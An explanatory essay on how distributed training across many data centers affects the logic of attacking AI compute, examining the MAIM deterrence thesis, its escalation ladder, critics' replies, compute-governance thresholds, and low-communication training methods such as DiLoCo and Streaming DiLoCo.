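# Distributed Training and the Logic of Attacking AI Compute

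## What is an attack on AI compute meant to do, and why does location matter?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security suppose that a state could stop a rival's most dangerous AI project by disabling the handful of very large data centers that house it. Under this targeting logic, an attack on compute (the computer chips, plus the buildings, power and cooling that keep them running) is worth making because the target is large, identifiable and singular. A target is singular if it is one site, or a very small set of sites, whose loss would by itself stop or badly delay a project. Distributed training means training one AI model on chips in several locations at once, under one owner's control. Developers have turned to it largely because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest projects. If a project is spread over twenty sites, it is as large as before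 and perhaps as easy to identify, but it may no longer be singular.

### Training, serving and research

A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. The computer feeds a batch of data through the model, works out which small changes to its parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) would reduce its errors, makes those changes and starts on the next batch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and power behind AI, describes a hypothetical run in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* with about 1.8 million such updates, about one every five seconds for 100 days. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, are trained in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant, as Jared Kaplan, chief science officer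 of the AI company Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

Serving, or inference, is running the finished model for users. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares training to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and serving to flying the fleet. Training draws power steadily for weeks or months, while the load from serving rises and falls with demand. The difference between training and serving matters to an attacker because once a training run has ended, the model is a set of files that anyone with a copy and enough chips can serve somewhere else.

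Developers use much of their compute to run experiments at many scales, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final runs behind released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the computation, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, an attacker who wrecks a final run leaves intact most of what the developer paid to learn, as long as the staff and their records survive.

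Research, training and serving all use the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) treats a developer's chips as one fleet for all three, and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs from cloud companies. The buildings are less interchangeable than the chips. Clancy and Naugle cite 100 kilowatts or more per rack for training and 15 to 30 for serving, though they expect the gap to narrow as AI agents, which pursue complex goals on their own, make serving more demanding. A site's use can change from one month to the next, and the company operating it may not be the one training the model.

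### How large is a run?

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total a run needs is the usual measure of its size. That total is a quantity. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a rate, and the two are easy to confuse because writers abbreviate them almost identically. They meet in a simple formula:

days of training = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

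Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, often around 30% in pretraining, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure groups of them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them are about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure how well the chips are connected, which matters a good deal for training across distance.

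The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, and treats this as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring big clusters. The largest models may have taken more. At 30% utilization, the formula gives roughly 39,000 H100s for 100 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the true number could be two or three times that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the fleet of a single developer, SpaceXAI, at about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The run would have occupied a modest part of that fleet, so stopping it would be a much smaller task than crippling the program behind it.

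A training run also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasizes their importance. It examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 thesis that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance and that this deters such bids. After interference, developers can go back to the last good checkpoint. If a checkpoint is stored away from the site, a developer whose site is destroyed loses the work done since that checkpoint, the hardware, and the time it takes to find other chips.

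### What an attacker might want

The narrowest aim is to stop one training run, because the attacker believes the resulting model would be dangerous or would give its owner a decisive advantage. A strike comes too late if the run has finished and copies of the model exist elsewhere.

A broader aim is to slow a rival's whole national program, which doesn't depend on stopping any particular training run. Clancy and Naugle model AI capability as the product of several inputs: chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. A country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks the electricity to run them. An adversary can try to degrade any of these inputs, and because each takes a different amount of time to replace, the choice of input affects how long the damage lasts. The attacker needs to know what share of total capacity it can remove and for how long.

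An attacker may instead want to knock out a service, such as a model that a rival's armed forces use or the cloud systems on which its banks depend. Or it may want to coerce a rival. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College observe in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute that data centers suit an adversary that wants to inflict losses or signal resolve, because they are large, fixed and expensive, and one hit harms every organization that relies on the building. They interpret Iran's strikes on commercial data centers in the Gulf that year as attacks of this kind. Such an attack can succeed without delaying any AI project.

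The measures range from secret to open. Espionage reveals what a rival is doing and does no damage by itself. Covert sabotage spoils a training run or its equipment while concealing who is responsible. A cyberattack works through software and networks, in secret or openly. A kinetic attack destroys things physically, for example with missiles or drones. MAIM's proponents arrange such measures on an escalation ladder, and MIRI argues for starting with the milder ones because this gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether they are enough. Location matters most for kinetic attacks, because a missile damages only what is near where it lands, and least for measures that work through people or software common to many sites.

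### Denial and punishment

States may also hope to get what they want by threatening an attack, without ever carrying it out. Deterrence is the use of a threat to dissuade someone from an unwanted act. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the act fail. MIRI's example is giving an ally weapons, which makes an invasion less likely to work. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the actor regret the act even if it succeeds, and MIRI's example is economic sanctions in response to aggression.

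Schaub (2009) puts the distinction in terms of expected value: a threat works if it brings the value of defiance below that of compliance, either by cutting the benefits of defiance or by raising its costs. Suppose a state thinks its AI project will succeed with probability p and would then be worth G, that defiance will bring punishment costing C, and that holding back is worth V. The threat deters if

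p × G − C < V

Dispersing a training run directly affects p, which denial aims to change, because a project that can lose several sites and carry on is harder to stop. Dispersal has little effect on C, which punishment aims to change, because a state that wants to punish can hit a port, a power company or an unrelated data center regardless of how the training run is laid out.

MIRI doubts that denial would be strong enough even against today's projects. If the prize is lasting world dominance, a delay may not deter a determined government, and the deterrer then moves toward punishment, which carries a higher risk of escalation. But the essay grants that governments are often averse to risk, and that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might hold one back even if the expected value favored going ahead. That chance falls as the investment spreads over more sites.

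### The five steps of the targeting logic

To deny a rival its project, an attacker has to find the site, know what it does, reach it, destroy enough of it, and keep the rival from rebuilding. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all five would be about 33%.

An attacker can find the site because it is too large to build unnoticed. Vogt and Kollars mention planned American campuses of seven to eleven gigawatts, one of them on forty thousand acres.

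A target must be *identifiable*, meaning that the attacker can tell what the data center is being used for. Its size alone doesn't show this. From outside, the attacker must distinguish a hall of chips training the feared model from a similar hall serving chatbots or running another tenant's experiments. A mistake would damage the wrong company's property and warn the company the attacker meant to hit.

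Whether an attacker can reach a data center depends mostly on geography and defenses. A data center is large and cannot move, which helps the attacker a little. But most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries' borders, which, Vogt and Kollars note, protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

To succeed, an attacker must destroy so much of the computing capacity that the remainder cannot finish the job in a useful time. Whether that is possible depends on whether the capacity is all at a single site, since destroying that site would then be enough. With 23 equal sites and a network that can route around a gap, losing one site at the start would stretch a 100-day run to about 105 days.

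Reconstitution means replacing lost capacity by rebuilding, reallocating surviving chips or finding ways to need fewer of them. Preventing it also depends on singularity, but here the possible substitutes include every suitable chip the owner could obtain, even those that had no part in the run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted for some 20% to 30% of the world total. Most of the rest belongs to companies with their own uses for it, and much of it is outside the owner's country, but a government could commandeer what is within its reach in an emergency. A data center can therefore be singular for a company's current run but not for the state behind it.

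### Degrees of dispersal

"Spread out" can describe very different arrangements. *Linked large sites* are a few big data centers joined by dedicated fiber. Epoch AI's scenario is near the upper end, with 23 sites of 300 to 800 megawatts each in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometer fiber network. Even the smallest site would hold about 110,000 chips. *Mid-size sites* are tens of data centers with thousands of chips each. *Small nodes* are hundreds or thousands of installations with a few dozen chips each.

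The scenario implies about 2.7 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, so a mid-size site with 5,000 chips draws 13 or 14 megawatts. That is less than the 20 or more megawatts that Vogt and Kollars give for a conventional data center, and the world has over ten thousand data centers. A node of 48 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as a single modern AI rack. Assuming, optimistically, that distance does not reduce efficiency, the 39,000-chip run described above would need a small part of one large site, thirteen mid-size sites of 3,000 chips, or about 800 small nodes.

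Who controls the chips is a separate matter from how widely they are scattered, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) criticizes policy discussions for conflating the two. It calls training *distributed* when a central entity coordinates it across physically distant pools of compute, and *decentralized* when a community contributes the chips and no central entity is in charge. Its example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers. Its example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors trained on different continents over ordinary internet connections. The second example is imperfect because, by the paper's own account, no project had yet eliminated central coordination entirely. xAI's Grok 3, with one owner and one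 location, represents the traditional arrangement.

Other sources use these terms inconsistently. Engineers long used "distributed" for any training on more than one chip. The Epoch AI scenario has "decentralized" in its title, but it is distributed as Kryś and colleagues define the term, because one developer is in control throughout.

The distinction matters to an attacker because a distributed run has an owner, whom a rival can threaten, bargain with or spy on. A fully decentralized run might have no obvious point of intervention and could reorganize around lost participants. Decentralized training is also much further from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. A state racing for advantage would more plausibly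 scatter chips it controls, and could do so even in small nodes.

Dispersal is one of several ways to protect compute. *Hardening* makes a site more difficult to reach and destroy, for instance by burying it or giving it air defense. *Concealment* makes it harder to find the site or know what it does. A state could use one of these protections without the others, for instance by burying a single well-known campus or running a dozen linked ones in plain view. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from March 2025, argues that spreading out a run would not hide it, because each data center would still be too big to keep secret and the fiber between them would require conspicuous construction. This argument is persuasive for large linked sites, but weaker for mid-size sites, which resemble thousands of ordinary buildings, and weaker still for rack-size nodes that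 communicate over existing lines, if a frontier run can work that way at all. The logic of targeting compute might therefore hold for some degrees of dispersal and not others.

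## Does strategic planning on AI assume one large target?

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (founder of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (of the data company Scale AI). Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the only state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everybody, so rivals have a reason to stop such a project whether or not they expect it to work as intended. It also argues that rivals can spy on AI projects and disrupt them fairly easily, while protecting the projects is slow and expensive. A government that bids for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project before it is finished. The hoped-for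 result is a standoff, loosely like the nuclear one, in which nobody makes the bid.

The motive doesn't depend on how many buildings the project occupies. The means might.

### Where the paper supposes a large site

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a single target most plainly when they criticize an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a proposal they credit to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. They imagine the government channeling AI chips into a compound in the desert. They argue that satellites would easily observe it, that an enemy could attack it first, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. This is a good argument against building the compound, but it applies much less to a government that anticipates these risks and puts its chips somewhere else.

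The paper also considers how a state might protect such a project, and its argument depends heavily on the size of the site. It argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so the builder would have to put it underground. According to the paper, construction would then take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the buried site would be prohibitively difficult. Cooling "the world's largest supercomputer" underground would also be much harder than cooling smaller underground installations. If small installations are easier to bury, a state that divided its chips among mid-size sites would face an easier engineering problem at each one, though it would have to solve it many times. The paper considers burial as a defense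 but not dispersal, either alone or combined with burial.

Its advice on where to build rests on a similar assumption. It recommends putting large data centers far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos and command posts, so that an attack would not endanger a city. A company can do this for a few campuses, but hardly for hundreds of small nodes, many of which would be in ordinary commercial buildings. The comparison with silos is also awkward because the superpowers built hundreds of them, partly so that no first strike could destroy them all.

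### Where it doesn't

Much of the paper would still apply if every AI project were scattered, because many of the actions it discusses don't require the chips to be in one place. A rival could spy on developers, plant or pressure insiders, secretly spoil a training run, attack computer systems over networks, or threaten things unrelated to AI well before the project goes online. Missile strikes come late in the paper's list, as something some leaders might contemplate if all else failed, and the paper calls them "likely unnecessary".

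So MAIM is more than a plan for bombing data centers, but the threat of strikes matters even if nobody expects to carry them out. Deterring a state that ignores spies and hackers requires it to believe that something worse could follow. The paper's argument that strikes are possible depends on data centers being large buildings above ground.

The paper does foresee this changing. It suggests that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's project and report only whether it obeys the agreed limits, and that such inspections could help in "the far future", when AI development needs less centralization or less computing power. It is doubtful that either change is that far off. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers when the paper came out, although these were large, linked sites, so the training was only slightly dispersed. A modest share of one big developer's chips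 could already supply enough computing power in a few months to train most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

### The escalation ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an AI project as a ladder, so that each side can tell how far the other has gone and is less likely to mistake a limited act for the start of a war. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are as follows.

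| Rung | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on a developer's communications, staff and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model, secretly degrade its training, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Attack data centers or their power plants over networks, or delete code |
| Kinetic attack | Physically attack data centers or the power plants that serve them |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centers on a large scale, or threaten assets unrelated to AI |

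The second-highest rung is a physical attack on data centers. The top rung is a large-scale attack on *many* data centers, which crosses a line that the paper labels as escalation to broader hostilities. The number of sites an attacker must hit therefore helps determine which kind of conflict it is starting. The paper doesn't specify how many data centers count as "many".

If the dangerous run occupies one campus, a state can in principle stop it, at least for a while, from the fourth rung. It can call the strike limited, and its rival may accept that. In the earlier example of 23 equal sites, an attacker would have to destroy 12 at the outset to make a run take twice as long, assuming the owner had no spare chips to bring in. It's hard to imagine any nuclear-armed government treating a dozen missile strikes on its territory as limited. An attacker facing tens of mid-size sites is plainly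 on the top rung, and one facing hundreds of small nodes may not be able to cause such a delay at all.

Dispersal thus takes away the option of stopping the training run with a limited strike. A state whose hackers have failed can hit two or three sites, knowing that the run will probably continue, or it can begin something close to a general war. The smaller attack might still frighten the rival into stopping, but it would work by coercion rather than by disabling the project.

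The paper's top rung includes both attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI, which mixes denial with punishment. A state prepared to go that far could hit other targets, and data centers are not obviously the best choice. Against a well-dispersed project, MAIM's most severe threat therefore resembles the threat of war that great powers already hold over each other, with AI as the reason. Whether that would deter a government that thinks it is about to win permanent dominance is a separate question, and MIRI doubts that delay or disruption would.

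An attacker that has to hit more sites will also hit more bystanders, particularly if the training run shares buildings with other tenants. The paper's precautions are meant to prevent this by having states tell destabilizing projects apart from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a data center that merely runs a consumer chatbot.

### The objection from dispersal, and the reply

Critics raised the problem soon after the paper appeared. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective and ask whether MAIM has them. Dispersal comes up under two of these, visibility and whether an attack would work. On visibility, they argue that a state can see missiles coming, but advances in distributed computing, or concealed data centers, might let a rival develop advanced AI in relative secrecy. They flatly deny that MAIM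 meets the visibility condition, but give the other condition a question mark.

In a few sentences, they give two different reasons to doubt that attacks would work. The first is that after an attack, the developer can rebuild the data center or move the training to another. This argument doesn't require distributed training. A run on a single campus can survive the loss of that campus if there is a checkpoint elsewhere and enough suitable chips to load it onto. For runs like those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, a big developer very likely has the chips. The owner would have to displace other work, and the new site would need the right networking, but a government that regarded the project as a matter of survival would accept these burdens.

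The second argument is that AI systems are becoming less tied to particular facilities. Wildeford and Delaney cite distributed cloud computing, decentralized training and the development of algorithms together, though these are quite different. Cloud computing spreads many customers' jobs over many buildings without dividing any one job, and decentralized training remains far from the frontier. The objection is stronger if it is about distributed training under a single owner. Even then, it depends on how many sites are used and how much speed is lost, and the article gives neither figure.

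If they're right, threats to sabotage a project have a credibility problem. Such a threat invites a counter-threat, and they point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They expect that a missile strike on a data center would probably be taken worse. A state might run that risk if it were nearly certain to stop its rival, but it is much less likely to do so when success is uncertain, and its rival knows this.

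A reply posted beneath the article defends MAIM and makes its premise unusually explicit. The reply separates what MAIM describes from what it recommends. On the descriptive side, it claims that states can observe and cripple rival projects "requiring vast centralization of compute", and that all large-scale AI development at the time was open to such severe disruption. It grants that limited visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. It adds that these problems don't yet seem pressing while security is terrible and frontier data centers are few, but that they will eventually need attention. It lists less centralized computing among the developments that could erode the vulnerability MAIM depends on, and suggests that states might agree to keep their compute centralized.

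This largely concedes the point. If projects are vulnerable because they need vast centralization, then MAIM's description holds only as long as they need it. The remaining disagreement is about timing and how much dispersal would end the vulnerability. The recommendation to deliberately keep compute concentrated also makes little sense unless developers could disperse it.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make much the same argument about buildings that Hendrycks had made before. They say that frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and too hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. They answer several of Wildeford and Delaney's other points, arguing for instance that MAIM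 is a doctrine of preemption and shouldn't have to meet conditions that apply to retaliation, but they don't answer the point about dispersal.

Their chosen precedent is the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, which included strikes on three nuclear sites in June 2025. The precedent fits a concentrated target well, because uranium enrichment needs special plants that a state can't easily split among hundreds of rooms in office parks. The dispute is over whether AI training can be split that way.

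### An older premise, and a weaker one

The idea of a single target datacenter is older than MAIM. MIRI begins its essay with a 2023 *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said that the participating countries should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Under the worldwide agreement he proposed, any very large unpermitted cluster would stand out, and the rest of the world would side with the attacker. Neither condition holds between two great powers racing each other.

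MIRI thinks that neither physical attacks nor cyberattacks would easily reach enough of a rival's hardware if the hardware is distributed. It proposes moving the red line (the act that triggers a response) to an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute into data centers. By the essay's own standard, a rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line. A red line at data centers is weak by this standard, because if a developer can train a dangerous model on scattered chips, it never has to gather them. A red line at chip manufacture would avoid this problem, because a dispersed run needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one.

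Proposals to regulate AI through its computing power rest on a related idea. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual rationale: compute can be detected, because training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power; access to it can be restricted, through export controls and licenses; and it can be counted. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to this approach.

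Some rules have depended on concentration more than others. An American executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on cloud companies that hosted clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. That corresponds to between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on numerical precision. The 39,000-chip run discussed earlier would have fallen below that threshold even in a single building, and a developer could have kept a larger run below it by dividing the chips among clusters. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act instead applies extra obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a total that doesn't depend on how many buildings are used. But regulators rely on developers to report the figure, and Ansari observes that neither the EU, the United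 States nor Britain has established an independent technical way of checking it. A developer that lied would have to be caught by other means, which is easier when sites are big.

Still, a regulator's plan assumes less than an attacker's. Inspectors need sites to be large enough to notice and distinctive enough to identify, but visiting twenty sites instead of one mainly adds travel costs. An attacker also needs there to be only one target, because each additional missile strike risks further escalation.

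Military and security writing tends to treat these properties as one. Vogt and Kollars, for example, emphasize the size of the campuses planned in the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centers as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Both descriptions are fair and explain why someone could damage a given data center, but they don't show whether the damage would stop an AI project with other data centers.

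### What planners appear to think

War plans are secret, so the evidence about how governments plan is indirect. The best evidence comes from RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the US government, and it suggests that officials mostly don't think in MAIM's terms.

RAND analysts have criticized MAIM by assuming many targets rather than one. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr has since summed up their view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, where he says that MAIM's basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China has any means short of nuclear weapons to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland.

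Mazarr's "hundreds" is far more than the "few frontier data centers" in the reply to Wildeford and Delaney, but the two can be at least partly reconciled because they apply to different goals. An attacker that wants to halt one training run, and believes its owner can't move it, only has to count the sites the run occupies, which might be a handful. An attacker that wants to hold back a whole country has to count every site to which the work might move, along with whatever else the country's AI industry depends on. Mazarr doesn't break the figure down, but it applies to this second goal. MAIM's stated purpose is to prevent a state from achieving dominance, and a state seeking dominance would surely commandeer whatever computing capacity it had left, so Mazarr's count seems closer to what MAIM would require. The smaller count is right for a company that is short of spare chips and has no government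 behind it.

Mazarr judges that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to be thinking along MAIM's lines so far. American officials and AI executives assume that they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports on Chinese official opinion, Chinese experts do not see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching, and they care as much about putting AI to use as about having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja think the security services are more alert. They argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to spy on rivals and prepare disruptions, and need little reason to target AI data centers as well. They are probably right about spying and hacking, but neither essay identifies a government plan to win a contest over superintelligence by destroying a few buildings.

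The idea has had advocates in Washington. CAIS AF, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, urged the Trump administration to base its AI Action Plan on the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and national competitiveness. This request isn't evidence that anyone adopted the policy. Meanwhile, much of the American policy discussion is about protecting data centers at home, which is the subject of *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025).

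RAND's newer proposals go further in that direction. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure, so that no one could expect to gain by attacking it first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the AI industry more resilient, to deter conflict without slowing American progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) These are recommendations too, and the three aren't independent opinions, since Mueller and Mazarr both worked on the earlier critique. But if governments followed these recommendations, planners on the other side would have even less reason to expect a single target.

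Iran's government has openly treated data centers as targets. After Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, the Revolutionary Guard issued a list of further targets. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that the list named dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Targeting that many sites makes sense for a state that wants to inflict losses, but it would be an odd way to stop a single training run.

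### Which parts need a singular target

The limited strike, meant to halt a project without starting a war between the two countries, is the part of MAIM that requires a single target. Without one, the fourth rung of the escalation ladder no longer offers a way to stop a determined rival. The argument that protection is hopelessly expensive also depends on size, because it is based on the cost of burying one enormous machine.

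Other parts of strategic planning don't require one large target, though some are easier with one. Spying is easier when there are fewer places to watch, but a spy inside the company may learn about the training run wherever it is. An insider, or an attack on software that all the sites share, might also affect a dispersed run. Cutting off the supply of new chips hurts a dispersed project as much as a concentrated one, though it doesn't affect chips already installed. Threats against ports, banks or armies don't depend on how the run is distributed.

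Even the activity that MAIM is most intended to prevent need not all happen in one building. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. Much of that work would be running copies of a finished model, and an owner can spread copies across data centers more easily than it can split a training run, because the copies don't need to be constantly synchronized. But some of the experiments the AIs order would need a great many chips working closely together.

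In an objection to MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the program either way. If that is so, and the attack does no other harm, even a small chance that the project will survive is a reason to continue, and dispersal increases that chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a rival that won't give up. It forces the rival to spend heavily on protection, which slows its research, and a rival that insists on protecting itself despite all demands for openness reveals its intentions.

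That answer is reasonable for a state that digs an enormous bunker, which is expensive and has few innocent explanations. It is weaker for a state that spreads out its chips. Developers already do this because electricity is scarce, so a rival would learn little about their intentions from it, and they would have paid much of the cost anyway. How much protection they gain depends on how finely they can divide a training run before it becomes too slow to be worthwhile.

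## How can one training run be spread across many sites?

Communication between the parts of a training run limits how finely a developer can divide it. Chips working on one model exchange data every few seconds, and connections between buildings are usually much slower than those inside them. The developer can install enough fiber to carry the normal traffic between sites, or change the training method so that the sites send less data.

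### Why chips normally sit close together

Large training runs rely on data parallelism. The developer loads a complete copy of the model onto each of several groups of chips and gives each group a different slice of the current batch of data. Each group runs its slice through the model and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update, which keeps the copies identical. For k groups with gradients g₁ to gₖ:

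average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) ÷ k

If the slices are equal, this average is the same gradient that a single machine would have computed from the whole batch, so dividing the work doesn't reduce the model's quality. But the groups have to average their gradients at every step, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

The gradient is as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per value, each exchange involves 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) as typical of connections in modern data centers and 100 megabits per second (Mbps) as typical of consumer internet. Sending 1,600 gigabits takes 4 seconds at the data center speed and 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, at the consumer speed. The run in Epoch AI's scenario makes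 1.8 million updates, so at 4.4 hours each it would last about 900 years.

Even these figures are slightly too favorable, because they count one copy of the gradient sent one way. Sites usually pass partial sums around a ring, and each of k sites then sends 2(k − 1)/k copies, which is one copy with two sites and almost two with many.

### Synchronizing less often

An obvious remedy is to average less often. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training procedure, adjusts a model after each batch. In *local SGD*, each site runs SGD on its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites average their parameters, which cuts the number of exchanges by a factor of H. Researchers had used the same idea to train models on mobile phones without collecting the owners' data. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them.

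Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication", and it nests one training procedure inside another. Round t works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same shared parameters, θ(t−1).
2. Site i takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and arrives at its own parameters, θᵢ(t).
3. The site computes its *pseudo-gradient*, the change in its parameters since the last synchronization: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
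4. The k sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ(t) = [Δ₁(t) + … + Δₖ(t)] ÷ k.
5. An outer update applies the average to the shared parameters:

m(t) = β × m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × [Δ(t) + β × m(t)]

6. Every site replaces its copy with θ(t), and the next round begins.

The pseudo-gradient is the old value minus the new one because an optimizer subtracts gradients. Momentum, m, is a running total of past changes that starts at zero. α sets the size of the update, and β sets how slowly old changes fade. If α is 1 and β is 0, the outer update is simple averaging.

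Suppose a parameter starts at 10 and two sites move it to 9.6 and 9.8. The average pseudo-gradient is 0.3, so simple averaging would give 9.7. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, the values Douillard and colleagues chose, the outer update subtracts about 0.4 instead. If the average pseudo-gradient is 0.3 again in the next round, the update subtracts about 0.57. Changes that persist from round to round therefore grow, while changes that keep reversing mostly cancel out.

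In DiLoCo's main test, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and synchronized every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data. A single copy that used the same computation to make eight times as many updates, one after another, reached 14.72, so DiLoCo saved time but used computation somewhat less efficiently. Perplexity was only 2.9% worse when the workers synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The experiments showed that the method worked for models of up to 400 million parameters, but not whether it would scale further.

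In the 100-billion-parameter example, the sites have to send less data at each synchronization as well as synchronize less often. Even if they synchronize only every 50 steps, each exchange takes 4.4 hours at 100 Mbps, which adds 320 seconds per step. Rahman assumes 150-fold compression, which cuts the exchange to about 107 seconds, or about 2 seconds per step. That delay is tolerable next to a five-second training step, and it may disappear if the sites can send and compute at the same time.

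### Sending in pieces while training continues

The original DiLoCo leaves the link idle for most of a round, then sends the whole model over it at once while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with three changes. It divides the model into fragments and synchronizes them in turn, so each fragment still goes H steps between exchanges but the traffic is spread more evenly. Each site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and merges the result when it arrives. The sites also send each value in 4 bits.

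Merging results up to ten steps late worsened the loss, the model's average prediction error, by less than 0.2%. With a billion-parameter model, two sites and 100 steps between exchanges, Streaming DiLoCo matched ordinary data parallelism while exchanging about 400 times fewer bits. The team estimated that training on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over a 1 Gbps link would take 109 hours with data parallelism and 0.88 hours with Streaming DiLoCo. With an infinitely fast link, it would take 0.67 hours.

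Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. As a model grows, the computation in each step can grow faster than the amount of data to exchange, which leaves more time to send it. In the team's simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips busy 95% of the time with 1 to 5 Gbps of bandwidth, whereas data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps.

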